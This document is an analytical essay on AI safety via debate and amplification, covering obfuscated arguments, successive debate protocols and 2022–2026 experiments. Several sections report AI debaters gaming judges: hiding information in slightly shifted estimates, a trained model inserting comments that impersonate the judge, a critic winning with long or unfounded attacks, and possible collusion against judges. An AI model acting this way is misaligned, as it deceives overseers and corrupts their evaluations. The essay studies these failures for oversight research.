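Debate depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. To refute a lie, a debater has to show the judge where the flaw is. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes "obfuscated arguments", which are false arguments that an honest debater cannot refute in this way, even though both debaters know the conclusion is wrong.

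Suppose Alice defends a false claim by splitting it into 100 parts, all of which must be true for the claim to hold. Only one part is false. Her opponent, Bob, knows that the claim is false, so he knows that it has a false part, but neither debater can tell which part it is. A judge with time to check five parts at random will find the false one 5% of the time. Otherwise the judge sees five true statements, and Bob insists that there is a flaw but can't identify it.

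Ruling against every argument of this kind would not help, because a true argument can look the same. If all 100 parts of Alice's argument are true, a dishonest Bob can still claim that one is false and that he doesn't know which.

Barnes and Christiano give a recipe for building such arguments in formal logic. To defend a false claim F, Alice picks a statement A that has an even chance of being true. She then argues for A and for "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is false. If A is true, "if A, then F" must be false, because F is false. She defends each the same way, using new statements. Every round doubles the number of parts but leaves only one false, so after seven rounds she has 128 parts and one flaw.

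*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) uses an example from number theory in which x is the product of two very large random primes. A quick test shows that x is not prime, but nobody knows a fast way to find its factors, and the security of RSA encryption depends on this. Alice claims that x is prime. She divides the numbers between 1 and x into intervals and says that none of them contains a factor. When Bob picks an interval, she divides it again. Bob knows from the quick test that she is wrong, but he would have to factor x to show where.

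Barnes and Christiano don't expect this example to defeat debate. Bob could explain to the judge that factors are hard to find, so his failure to find one means little. They were more worried about physics, because they could build obfuscated arguments for every physics question they had been studying and saw no similar clue that would alert the judge. A physicist may know an answer from long experience with similar problems, but the only argument a layperson could follow may be so long that the physicist can't find a mistake in it either.

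They concluded that judges could trust arguments that are either short enough for a debater to find a single flaw or robust enough to remain correct unless they contain many flaws. The later repairs to debate rely on one or the other of these properties.

### Cross-examination

When Barnes and Christiano reported the problem, debate already had one important fix, called cross-examination. Debaters had been making vague statements and later giving them whatever meaning was convenient. With cross-examination, the developers save a copy of a debater whenever it makes a statement, and the opponent can question that copy later. The copy doesn't know how the debate has gone since, so it can't adjust its answers to fit.

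The new assumption is that the copies cannot coordinate. Under this assumption, debate between players with unlimited computing power can settle any problem in NEXP, beyond the PSPACE result for the original game. The judge could in principle settle a question whose full justification is exponentially long, provided a person could follow each step.

Debaters with unlimited computing power would never face an obfuscated argument, because they could check all 100 parts or factor x. The theorem doesn't apply to debaters who can't do this, and people debating under these rules did encounter obfuscated arguments.

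### Doubly-efficient debate

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed protocols in which the honest debater needs only slightly more computation than solving the problem takes, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. In the simplest version with cross-examination, Alice writes out every step of her argument, Bob names one step he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. An obfuscated argument in 100 parts fails because all 100 are written out and Bob can check each one.

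The theorem covers any problem a computer could solve in a moderate number of steps with access to human judgments. The judge needs a fixed number of those judgments, however long the argument is. For example, if Alice drafts a contract, people might need to check only as many sentences for a 1,000-page contract as for a ten-page one.

A further theorem allows for disagreement between people. In the paper's example, Alice reviews studies of whether caffeine helps students learn, and leaves one out because she estimates a 75% chance that a person would find a serious flaw in its methods. If Bob challenges this, human raters look at the study, and Alice wins if close to 75% of them see the flaw. The theorem requires that small changes in people's judgments have only a limited effect on the final answer. If every judgment's probability shifts by at most 1 percentage point, the probability of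 the final answer must shift by less than K points, where K is a fixed number. The number of ratings the judge needs is proportional to K². The proof isn't designed to keep this number small, and with K = 1, the published protocol requires roughly 20 million ratings of the disputed step.

Compared with cross-examination alone, this version adds the prediction that an honest debater of limited ability can win. It also adds two assumptions: that Alice can write out the whole argument in steps that people could check, and that the debaters can predict how people would judge each step. The first assumption gives up part of the original hope, which was that debaters could settle a question by exploring a small part of an argument too long for anyone to write.

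### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras returned to longer arguments in 2025 with a protocol in which Bob no longer has to find the flaw. He only has to give reasonable probabilities. The protocol works as follows:

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob estimates the probability that the answer is yes.
2. Alice says whether Bob's estimate is too high, too low or about right. She then breaks the question into subclaims that together settle it.
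3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely they are to be true or false together.
4. The system works out what these probabilities imply for the question. If the result differs from Bob's earlier estimate in the direction that Alice predicted, she gains points in proportion to the difference. If it differs in the other direction, she loses points. Bob's score is always the opposite of hers.
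5. Alice picks one subclaim, and they repeat steps 2 to 4 for it.
6. When they reach a claim simple enough for a person to judge, the system scores Bob's last estimate against that person's verdict.

Alice also gets a small reward at the start if her answer agrees with Bob's first estimate. The points at stake grow each round, so if Bob lies early on, he loses more when the lie is exposed than he gained from it.

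If Alice presents her false claim in 100 parts, Bob can say that exactly one part is false and that each has a 1% chance of being false. These estimates are consistent with the claim being false. Alice has to pick a part, and it will almost certainly be true. Bob gave that part a 99% chance of being true, so his estimate is off by only 1 point and Alice earns almost nothing, even though nobody has found the flaw.

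A dishonest Bob could say the same about a true argument, so the protocol needs a condition called stability. Suppose the answer to each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε. The breakdown is ρ-stable if the conclusion then changes with probability at most ρ × ε. If one random part of the 100-part argument is made false, each part has only a 1% chance of being wrong, but the conclusion is always overturned, so ρ is 100. Suppose instead that a claim is true if most studies support it, and two thirds of them do. A quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to overturn the conclusion, so ρ is 4.

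The theorem has two parts. First, if Alice is honest, can answer every subclaim and can find a stable breakdown of depth d, her expected score is at least 1/ρ^(d+1), whatever Bob does. Second, for any strategy Alice uses, Bob has a strategy that needs only moderately more computation than hers and limits her average score to about 1/ρ^(d+1) times the share of questions she answers correctly. This limit holds even if her arguments are unstable and nobody can find the flaws in them, so Alice does best by answering correctly.

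The new prediction, compared with doubly-efficient debate, is that debate can settle questions whose arguments nobody writes out in full, provided the arguments are stable. The protocol rejects unstable arguments even when they are true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot tell true unstable arguments from false ones, which is the problem Barnes and Christiano posed.

The proof also leaves it to training to find a suitable Bob. It shows that one exists by describing a procedure that nobody could run, because each step requires knowing the correct answers. The bound on his size includes a factor of q × 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in each breakdown. This factor is about 11 billion for ten subclaims and more than the number of atoms in the observable universe for 100, so Alice would have to break questions into a few subclaims at a time.

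The main theorem in the 2025 preprint was wrong because of how the preprint defined stability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, who did not write the preprint, found and corrected the error. The July 2026 paper uses the new definition.

### Two protocols from 2026

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, February 2026) examines how much of a debate the judge has to read. Alice writes down every step of the calculation that the judge would otherwise have to do, and Bob points to one step. The judge reads Bob's answer and three values from Alice's record. Under the resulting bound, the judge reads at most 43 bits to check a calculation with a trillion steps. More generally, by the paper's theorem, the number of bits the judge must read for any problem debate can settle efficiently grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size.

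This prediction about human effort is new and precise, but it again assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. The paper leaves open whether it holds for limited debaters, so the result does not help with obfuscated arguments.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) keeps the stability condition but replaces Bob's probabilities with a simpler choice. If Bob shows that Alice's breakdown depends too heavily on a few subclaims, she loses at once. Otherwise, he picks a subclaim at random, with higher chances for those that matter more, and the debate continues on that one.

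Suppose Alice says 66 of 99 papers support a claim. If most of the papers do not support it, she must be wrong about at least 17 of the 66, so checking one of them at random has about a one-in-four chance of revealing an error. If she instead says 50 papers support it, a single error would change the result, and Bob can object that the argument is too sensitive.

With three levels of such breakdowns, one run of the debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a false claim. About 290 runs would catch it 99% of the time, whereas checking everything would mean judging about 970,000 bottom-level items.

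The protocol covers the same arguments as prover-estimator debate, but its guarantee holds for each question rather than only on average. Honest play is also each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, whereas in prover-estimator debate Bob's winning strategy could depend on Alice's in complicated ways.

Li and colleagues also prove that any protocol that can learn about human judgment only by asking for judgments needs a number of them roughly proportional to ρ^d, so no such protocol can do much better than theirs. For the 100-part argument, a checker that is right at least 90% of the time has to ask about at least 80 parts. A protocol that needs fewer judgments would have to use some knowledge of how people reach them, which all the earlier theory treats as a black box.

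### Problems that the theorems leave open

Even a debater who wins honestly may be pursuing another aim. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows how this could happen in doubly-efficient debate. Because people's judgments vary, the judge has to accept estimates that are slightly off. The debater can use this tolerance to pass on unrelated information, for example by reporting 75.1% instead of 75% whenever a hidden fact is true. Each report reveals very little, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds, and the verdict is still correct.

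This is consistent with the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, since Alice does not need to win with a false answer, but it shows that the claim is not enough to make the whole interaction safe. Holland and colleagues suggest checking for small errors that persist over several rounds. This limits the strategy they studied but gives the judge more work, and it does not guarantee that the debate conveys nothing else.

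Mistakes by the judge are a more direct threat. All these protocols end with a human verdict on one small question, and a dishonest debater may be able to choose that question. If Alice can predict people's mistakes, she can look for a way to break down a false claim so that the final question is one people tend to get wrong, as Bob could when he searched the holiday destinations. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports that a theoretical paper by Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata reached a similar conclusion, that systematic errors by judges could let dishonest debaters win. According to *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), debate training with current models also leads debaters to exploit the judge by default, unless developers restrict them.

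A jury improves on a single judge only if the jurors make different mistakes. A majority of five judges who are each right 80% of the time will be right about 94% of the time if their errors are independent, but only 80% of the time if they always err together. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best panel of three AI judges was right 89.61% of the time, 0.06 percentage points more than the best single judge, because the top judges shared most of their mistakes. Carro and colleagues found that when most of a panel of identical AI judges shared a false belief, voting preserved it, and adding more judges did not help.

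### The ledger for debate theory

| Failure | Repair | New prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debaters change the meaning of vague statements. | Cross-examination of copies that cannot coordinate | Debaters with unlimited power can settle problems in NEXP. | Proved, but obfuscated arguments still defeat limited debaters |
| Nobody can find the flaw in a long argument. | Doubly-efficient debate, with the whole argument written out | An honest debater with limited computing power can win, and the number of human judgments does not grow with the argument. | Proved |
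| Some arguments are too long to write out. | Prover-estimator debate, for stable arguments | Honest answers score best on average, without anyone writing out the whole argument. | First proof wrong, corrected version proved |
| Earlier theory ignored the judge's reading time. | A judge who reads only the disputed step, with unlimited debaters | Reading grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size. | Proved, but no help with obfuscated arguments |
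| Prover-estimator debate works only on average. | A challenge to sensitive arguments, or a random check | Each false answer has a known minimum chance of exposure. | Proved, along with a limit on any better protocol |
| A debater passes on hidden information while winning honestly. | A check for errors that persist over several rounds | The debater can pass on less information in this way. | Shown for one strategy |
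| Judges share a bias. | Diverse juries | Mixed panels correct errors that uniform panels keep. | Some support from AI panels, but the test changed both the models and their assigned personas |

### Progress or a claim kept alive

The case for progress is that most of these repairs did more than explain away a failure. Doubly-efficient debate extended the guarantee to honest debaters with limited computing power, and prover-estimator debate extended it to arguments that nobody writes out. The October protocol then covered individual questions and came with a limit on what any replacement could achieve. Barnes and Christiano had already named robust arguments as a likely exception in 2020, so stability was not an afterthought either. It resembles step five's restriction to solids without holes. Once people agree on how the parts support the conclusion, Bob can calculate an argument's sensitivity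 before anyone knows whether it is true.

The opposing case is that a proof only shows what follows from its assumptions. Lakatos also required some new predictions to come true, and a theorem about idealized debaters cannot show that predictions about real debaters have come true. The examples of stable arguments in these papers are invented, and they depend on counting a claim as true if most published papers support it, a rule that a debater could reasonably dispute.

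The closest thing to real evidence is discouraging. Barnes and Christiano found that even honest arguments about physics could be long and depend on almost every step. To side with the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a single step. If the questions people most need help with typically require arguments like these, the newer protocols would reject many correct answers.

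The later theory also relies less on debate. In Li and colleagues' protocol, Bob measures how sensitive the argument is and draws a subclaim at random, so he doesn't need to know which subclaims are false. A simple program could do the same if the argument's structure were explicit. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) uses no opponent. Li and colleagues note that one such single-prover method works if the result is robust to errors in a small share of the human judgments, which is a special case of their own condition. Stability may therefore explain more of the newer guarantees than competition does, even though competition was part of debate's original core.

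The theory is progressive as mathematics, but it supports a narrower claim than the one made in 2018. It now covers arguments that someone can write out in full or that remain correct despite a few mistakes, provided the judge has no systematic errors that a debater can exploit. Whether this is progress for the agenda depends on how many important arguments qualify. Researchers could find out by collecting real arguments, such as those in literature reviews and code reviews, and calculating ρ for each before any debate. The theory predicts that judges will do well on arguments with a low ρ. If few arguments have a low ρ, or if judges do no better on the ones that do, the stability condition will have protected the claim without making it useful.

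### Whether amplification has the same problem

Barnes and Christiano think obfuscated arguments may limit amplification as well as debate, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues agree that the problem occurs in both. In amplification, someone may break a question into subquestions that the model cannot answer. According to a reply under Barnes and Christiano's post, people can't always tell the resulting tree of answers from a sound one without unpacking all of it.

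The two agendas therefore share an important claim, that people can trust a large structure of small steps without checking every step. This shared weakness doesn't make them the same idea, and whether the same repairs work for both matters more. Stability should help amplification too. In the earlier example, an answer that needed all three subanswers was right about 86% of the time. If it needed only two of the three, it would be right about 99% of the time. Scoring Bob's probabilities would be harder to apply to amplification, which ordinarily has no opponent to score.

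The original debate game and amplification therefore overlap but differ at their core. The October 2026 protocol is closer to amplification because it is mainly a tree of subclaims with random checks, and developers could add such checks to amplification too. The main remaining difference is that developers still train Alice to win, whereas they train the model in ordinary amplification to imitate.

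## Applying the test to debate experiments

The theorems about debate assume ideal debaters or ideal judges. Experiments use language models and ordinary people, and check the judge's verdicts against answers the researchers already know. The experiments also need a baseline without debate, since a judge may get the answer right anyway.

### Consultancy as the baseline

The usual baseline is consultancy, in which a judge questions one AI adviser who argues for an assigned answer that is correct half the time. The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* calls consultancy the stand-in for RLHF, because in ordinary feedback training a person also hears only one side. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) explain in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* that assigning answers at random simulates the worst case, in which human feedback can't distinguish right answers from wrong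 ones.

This makes consultancy easy to beat. A judge who believes everything the adviser says will be right 50% of the time. If the adviser can choose its answer and chooses correctly 80% of the time, the same judge will be right 80% of the time. Researchers call this version open consultancy, and it is closer to how people normally use AI. A result that debate beats consultancy therefore means little unless we know which version the researchers used and how well the judge does without help.

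### The record from 2022 to 2024

In 2022 Parrish and colleagues had people debate questions about long texts for one or two turns, and the judges did not become significantly more accurate.

Later experiments hid the text from the judge. The debaters had read a story of several thousand words and could show the judge passages from it, which software verified. In 2023 Michael and colleagues found that debate helped when skilled people argued, but not when GPT-4 did. The following year Khan and colleagues reported gains with AI debaters, and found that optimizing them to be persuasive made judges more accurate. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported a gain from training the debaters, which an earlier attempt had failed to show.

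Kenton and colleagues tested debate on nine sets of questions, most of which did not involve a text hidden from the judge. Debate beat assigned consultancy on all nine. It also beat a judge answering alone when there was a hidden text, although letting the judge read the text worked at least as well. On mathematics, logic and general knowledge, debate had little or no advantage over the judge answering alone.

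The experiments also included a setup in which the models chose which answer to defend. In open consultancy, the adviser convinced the judge equally often whether its chosen answer was right or wrong. In debate, the judge was much better at rejecting a wrong choice than in consultancy, and slightly worse at accepting a right one.

### Whether hiding the text was a retreat

Debate did well mainly when the debaters had a text that was hidden from the judge. Anyone can check for that condition in advance, just as they can check that a solid has no holes before applying a formula restricted to such solids, although one could still describe this history as a claim shrinking to fit the evidence. The restricted claim also led to the prediction that more persuasive debaters would make judges more accurate. This could easily have been false, because persuasive models might have been just as good at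 defending lies.

The hidden text makes the gains harder to interpret. An adviser in consultancy can also quote the story, so quotations alone don't explain debate's lead. But a second debater adds quotations chosen to support the other side, and the judge may benefit from this extra information without getting any better at checking arguments.

The restriction would have been degenerating if debate's supporters had responded to the mixed results by saying that they had only ever meant debate for hidden texts. That would have abandoned the original goal, since a superhuman system would reason better than its judges as well as know more. Kenton and colleagues instead pointed out that they had not trained the debaters. They also suspected that AI judges had learned to answer questions directly and were less prepared to judge debates. Both explanations could have been excuses, but researchers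 could test them by training the debaters or using human judges, and by late 2026 they had done both.

### A condition found after the results

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, looked for a condition that explains when debate works without training or hidden texts. One model solved a problem, a critic said whether it agreed and why, and a weaker model judged the solution. They tested five pairs of debaters and judges on 976 programming problems or 120 logic puzzles, with open consultancy as the baseline.

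Judges are scored by macro-F1, which averages their performance on correct solutions and on incorrect ones. On the logic puzzles, a judge that approved every solution one of the debaters wrote would be right 60.8% of the time but have a macro-F1 of only 0.378.

Debate raised this score by 7 to 16 points for three of the pairs, mostly because judges approved fewer wrong solutions. It made no significant difference for the other two. Elasky and colleagues concluded that for debate to help, the critic must be better than the judge at recognizing correct solutions, and the judge must check the critic's claims. They reviewed correct verdicts from one pair that showed no significant difference, and found that the judge did its own checking in 67% to 82% of them under consultancy, but in only 16% to 31% after hearing a critic.

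A developer could measure both parts of this condition before relying on debate. But the researchers derived the condition from the same five pairs it explains, so it is an accommodation of those results, not a prediction. The three successful pairs were also the most capable, which would explain the results equally well.

A June update, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), added three pairs of models on mathematics problems and found that debate improved on consultancy in two. One was OpenAI's gpt-oss pair, which had shown no gain on programming. On mathematics, its judge scored 0.746 with debate, 0.682 with consultancy, and 0.750 when it saw only the solution. The adviser's arguments in consultancy had misled the judge, and debate did no better than showing it only the solution. In four of the eight combinations of models and tasks, debate beat showing the judge only the solution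 by more than about one point.

The design also did not require the two models to compete, since the critic was free to agree with the solution. A commenter said that this "just sounds like a scaffolded grader", and the researchers agreed that it was not adversarial. Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference. If competition belongs to debate's hard core, these gains support using a second model's assessment, as recursive reward modeling also does, rather than debate.

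### Training the debaters

Two experiments in 2026 trained models on mathematics problems with a weaker AI judge supplying the reward. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* reports one and describes the other, by Wells and colleagues, as concurrent work. Before running their experiment, Wells and colleagues expected debate to produce more accurate solutions than training on the judge's verdict alone, but less accurate ones than training on the correct answers. Their results with a weak judge matched this expectation, though they reported only one run of each method.

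The critic also learned to exploit the judge with harsh, unfounded criticism, and the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. The accuracy of the model being trained can still rise under such a judge. If the judge accepts 20% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones, the model still gets more reward for being correct. But the judge's verdict on any particular solution would be unreliable.

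The larger experiment, by researchers at Google DeepMind, compared debate with reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which an AI judge's verdicts replace human ones. In the baseline, a model called Alice solved a problem and the judge decided whether the answer was correct. In debate, the same model also played Bob, who criticized the solution before the judge decided. The judge voted eight times on each solution. If six of the votes went to Alice, Alice received a reward of 0.75 and Bob 0.25. The judge never changed, and the researchers used the correct answers only to measure results.

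In the baseline, Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy peaked and then fell. She learned to insert comments impersonating the judge or Bob, and less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions contained such comments. With debate, her accuracy leveled off near its peak. The researchers consider this stability more important than the height of the peak because, without correct answers to check against, developers would not know when to stop training.

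Peak accuracy on new problems was 72.63% for the baseline and 74.74% for debate. A model trained directly on the correct answers reached 77.30%, which serves as the ceiling. Debate therefore recovered

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67,

or about 45% of the gap.

This percentage is not comparable with the PGR figures for weak-to-strong generalization, which are measured from the supervisor's own accuracy. The judge in this experiment solved 66.7% of the problems on its own. Measured from that baseline, plain AI feedback recovered 56% of the gap and debate recovered 76%.

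The 45% is also imprecise because the gap is small and the ceiling comes from a single run. The 95% interval for the ceiling extends down to 75.85%, and a ceiling that low would raise debate's share to about 66%. The researchers also cut the learning rate to a quarter for debate to keep training stable, and only half of each batch trained Alice to solve problems. Slower learning may have delayed some of the reward hacking, and a baseline run at the same pace would show how much.

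With the normal judge, the researchers found no advantage in letting Alice reply to Bob. They hypothesized that extra rounds would help more when the judge could not solve the problems alone, so they weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its responses to 50 words. Letting Alice reply then improved both her accuracy and the judge's reliability.

### The critic's word limit

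These results depended on limiting the length of Bob's critiques. In preliminary runs without a limit, Bob wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favored length. Accuracy then collapsed, according to the researchers' account, also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*.

The word limit is an auxiliary assumption, but there are two reasons not to dismiss it as ad hoc. Irving and colleagues already had debaters make short statements in 2018, and limits of 50, 100 and 150 words produced similar results, so success did not depend on one exact number. Still, the researchers added the limit after a failure and tested it on the same kind of problem. The evidence would be stronger if they fixed a limit in advance and it worked with a different judge on a different kind of task.

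The limit may also narrow debate's central claim. Alice's solution can be as long as she likes, but Bob has at most 150 words to refute it. If an error takes 300 words to explain, Alice may win with a false answer because Bob runs out of space. Nobody can tell in advance which solutions contain such errors, so this restriction is harder to apply than the one to hidden texts. Experiments could still test whether debate does worse on problems whose typical errors take longer to explain.

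In another change, the researchers say the protocol can work correctly even if Bob lies. They compare him to a defense attorney who argues his case regardless of guilt, and they keep only Alice's first answer after training, as the 2018 proposal allowed. Debate then requires only that correct solutions survive Bob's attacks more often than wrong ones do. This is weaker than the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and a reviewer should record it separately. Evidence for the weaker claim does not show that a judge can believe what the debaters say.

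### People as judges

Carro and colleagues tested human judges on claims about ten scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft and quantum computers. In one group, each judge chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In a separate group that questioned a single adviser, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%.

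The study's 507 participants were spread over five experiments. The percentages are consistent with about 92 people in the debate group and 80 in the consultancy group. The debate group started well below the 50% that guessing would give, which left it more room to improve. The two groups' final scores differ by about nine points, which could easily happen by chance in groups this small. The improvement within the debate group is better supported than debate's advantage over consultancy.

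AI judges gave mixed results. Without any instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although that fall was not statistically significant. Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

The contrast between people and models fits Kenton and colleagues' suspicion that AI judges are poorly prepared for debates. Carro and colleagues instead propose that the larger models probably knew many of the facts already and had little to learn from a debate. Testing models on facts discovered after their training could help separate these explanations.

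Human judges can also be manipulated. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered study in which rhetorical tricks shifted people's verdicts toward the side using them, as predicted.

### The ledger for debate experiments

| Prediction or claim | Made by | Before or after the data | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI judges are poorly prepared for debates, so human judges may benefit more. | Kenton and colleagues, to explain their mixed results | After their own data, before the 2026 study with people | People improved and AI judges gave mixed results, but the models may have known the facts already. |
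| Debate helps if the critic judges better than the judge, and the judge checks the critic's claims. | Elasky and colleagues | After, from the five pairs it explains | Two of three later pairs gained over consultancy, but only one of them gained over seeing the solution alone. |
| Debate training falls between judge feedback and training on correct answers. | Wells and colleagues | Before | Confirmed in one run with a weak judge, which the critic learned to exploit |
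| Debate training reduces reward hacking. | *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* | No figure stated in advance | 45% of the gap recovered and accuracy maintained, with a word limit added after earlier runs failed |
| A weaker judge benefits more from extra rounds. | The same researchers | Before, by their account | Confirmed on mathematics problems |
| Debate can correct people's mistaken beliefs. | Carro and colleagues | Comparison planned in advance, with a sample size based on an assumed medium effect | Accuracy rose by 16 points from a low start. |

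The record is modestly progressive. Researchers' explanations for the mixed results of 2024 led to new experiments, several of which turned out as debate's supporters had hoped. But few of the predictions specified an effect size, and the most impressive result relied on a repair that nobody has yet tested independently.

### What separates debate from plain feedback

In the DeepMind experiment, debate and plain feedback used the same starting model and the same judge, but each failed in a way the other did not. Under plain feedback, Alice learned to impersonate the judge, which she did not do late in debate training. In debate without a word limit, Bob overwhelmed the judge, which cannot happen under plain feedback because Bob does not take part. Because these failures concern debate's claims about competition and the quality of the judge, they are better evidence of a real difference than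 the performance gap between DPO and RLHF, which both rely on the same claim.

The baseline differed slightly from reward modeling because an AI judge scored each solution directly, without a reward model trained on human preferences. In a preliminary test, the researchers had the judge choose the better of two solutions, as people usually do in RLHF. Alice exploited the judge even faster in this setup. This suggests that the baseline was not unusually easy to beat, but it doesn't replace a comparison with feedback from people.

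It is less clear whether debate's advantage comes from competition or just from having a critic. If an untrained critic works equally well, the method is hard to distinguish from recursive reward modeling, in which AI assistants help the judge. The evidence conflicts. In preliminary runs, the DeepMind researchers found that debate with a fixed critic did no better than plain feedback, and they concluded that Bob, the critic, has to learn alongside Alice.

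Arcadia Alignment, a research group, found no clear benefit from improving the critic. Its researchers simulated better-optimized players without training any models. They generated 50 solutions to each problem and 50 critiques of each solution, then used the judge's scores to choose among them. Adding a critic generally made the chosen solutions more accurate, but choosing the most damaging critiques made almost no further difference.

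The two findings may be compatible. Choosing the best of a few samples puts less pressure on the judge than thousands of training steps, during which Alice could learn tricks that work on any fixed critic. Arcadia's main experiments also used only 28 questions, and the group says its results do not settle whether improving the critic helps. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) shows theoretically that models can sometimes learn better from debaters who cooperate than from debaters who compete. The most useful next experiment would train Alice against a fixed Bob and against a learning Bob, with the same word limit and learning rate. If the results were the same, competition would no longer look essential, which would undermine the claim that most clearly separates debate from assisted feedback.

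### Tasks without checkable answers

All of these experiments used questions with known answers so that researchers could measure accuracy. But developers who have the correct answers can train on them directly, as the DeepMind researchers did to find their ceiling. Debate is meant for work without an answer key, such as open-ended research or summarizing long documents, where persuasive but wrong arguments may be harder to recognize than in mathematics.

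The DeepMind researchers suggest using a stronger AI judge in place of correct answers on such tasks. This would be practical, but the stronger judge may share mistakes with the models it evaluates. Debate could then appear to succeed by producing answers that they all wrongly prefer.

The experiments also provide little evidence about models that already intend to deceive. When the DeepMind researchers instructed Alice to give wrong answers, Alice soon learned to ignore the instruction during training, but this happened under plain feedback as well as debate. The researchers call this a relatively mild test and acknowledge that already misaligned models could collude to fool the judge.

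Most of the experiments also test simpler games than those in the recent theory. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained language models under prover-estimator debate and report misaligned incentives, even though they had carefully matched the rewards to the theory's assumptions.

Researchers could test debate under conditions closer to its intended use by choosing tasks that take experts several days to evaluate, such as finding the flaws in a research plan. They could train some models with debate and others with plain feedback, then have experts grade a random sample of the results without knowing which method produced them. If the researchers stated beforehand how much better they expected debate to do, the ledger would have its first clear prediction about the kind of work debate was designed for.

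## Applying the test to amplification and reward modeling

Researchers still test debate under its own name, but hardly anyone has done so with amplification since about 2021. Reward modeling became standard practice, but its users have since replaced many of its parts. A reviewer has to work out how much of each 2018 proposal is left.

### Amplification on toy tasks

In one of the five tasks from the 2018 experiments, for example, the model sees a rule for rearranging 64 items and must work out where an item ends up after the rule is applied repeatedly. To find where an item lands after 12 rounds, a hand-written program has the model answer two subquestions: where the item lands after six rounds, and where an item starting from that position lands after six more. The program gets guaranteed correct answers only to the smallest questions, such as where an item lands after one round.

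Christiano and colleagues needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to this program per task, whereas training directly on correct answers took tens of millions of examples. If a person had supplied the decompositions or the answers, amplification would have cut that person's work roughly a thousandfold while using about twice as much computation per question. The researchers predicted a similar reduction on realistic tasks, because breaking up a task is easier than solving it without help.

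This was a new prediction, and it could easily fail. The toy questions included every subquestion the program would ask, so the model practiced them all. On a real task, developers would have to work out which subquestions people might need and train the model on those too. The paper left that test to later work.

### Ought's experiments with people

Ought, a nonprofit research group, studied whether people can solve a hard problem by splitting it into small pieces and handing them to others who never see the whole. It called this idea factored cognition. Ought (2018) described seven one-hour online sessions with seven to ten participants each. Most of the sessions were spent on reading comprehension questions from the SAT, an American college entrance exam. Ought called the sessions exploratory and did not offer them as substantial evidence for or against the idea. According to Ought's *What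 we do and why* (2019), its goal for the first half of 2019 was to reach a point where it could gather such evidence.

Ought's participants had been answering questions by splitting them into parts. By October 2019, Ought had them splitting up the evaluation of an expert's work instead. More than 60 people were spending a combined total of over 150 hours a week on this.

In Ought's (2020) experiments on arguments for true and false claims, evaluation without a breakdown of the argument did no better than chance at telling the claims apart. With one or two levels of breakdown, it beat chance across a range of settings. But participants' judgments varied so much that the results depended on how Ought combined them, and the analysis was exploratory, with no setting chosen in advance. Evans (2020) announced the results in a forum post, *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of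 arguments*, where Wei Dai found them not very conclusive and asked whether they were the last.

A failure would also have been hard to interpret. Ought had discussed tasks as hard as the hardest exercise in a textbook, for participants who had not read the book. Even if people with limited time could not solve them, copies of a model that can work for much longer might.

Ought then turned to language models. In one project, people inspected each step of a program that used a language model to answer questions about research papers, and fixed the steps that went wrong. Accuracy on one set of questions rose from 38% to 69%. This is good evidence that people can improve a decomposition when they can see where it fails. However, amplification also requires training a model on the combined answers and repeating the process, which the project did not do.

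OpenAI came closer in 2021, when Jeff Wu and colleagues trained GPT-3 to summarize whole books. The model summarized short passages, then summarized those summaries, and so on up to the full book. People could judge the higher-level summaries quickly, without reading the book, by comparing them with the model's earlier summaries. The results were as good as human-written summaries for about 5% of books. But a fixed rule divided the text, so the experiment did not show whether people can find useful subquestions when a task has no obvious parts.

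### Who still uses the name

In work from 2025 and 2026, amplification appears mostly in lists of oversight methods and in citations. For example, *RLSR* (2025), a paper about training models on rewards they assign themselves, cites the 2018 amplification paper, but its method has no person coordinating copies of the model. Counting citations would therefore exaggerate how much work continues the agenda.

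Mai, Kaczér and colleagues (2025) propose a closer descendant in *Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values*. They think having humans break down tasks is too hard to scale, so they have a reasoning model do it. Developers keep an AI system of roughly human ability aligned with people's current values, and that system solves and judges each piece. The reasoning model then combines the solutions, and an automatic verifier checks whether the result is correct.

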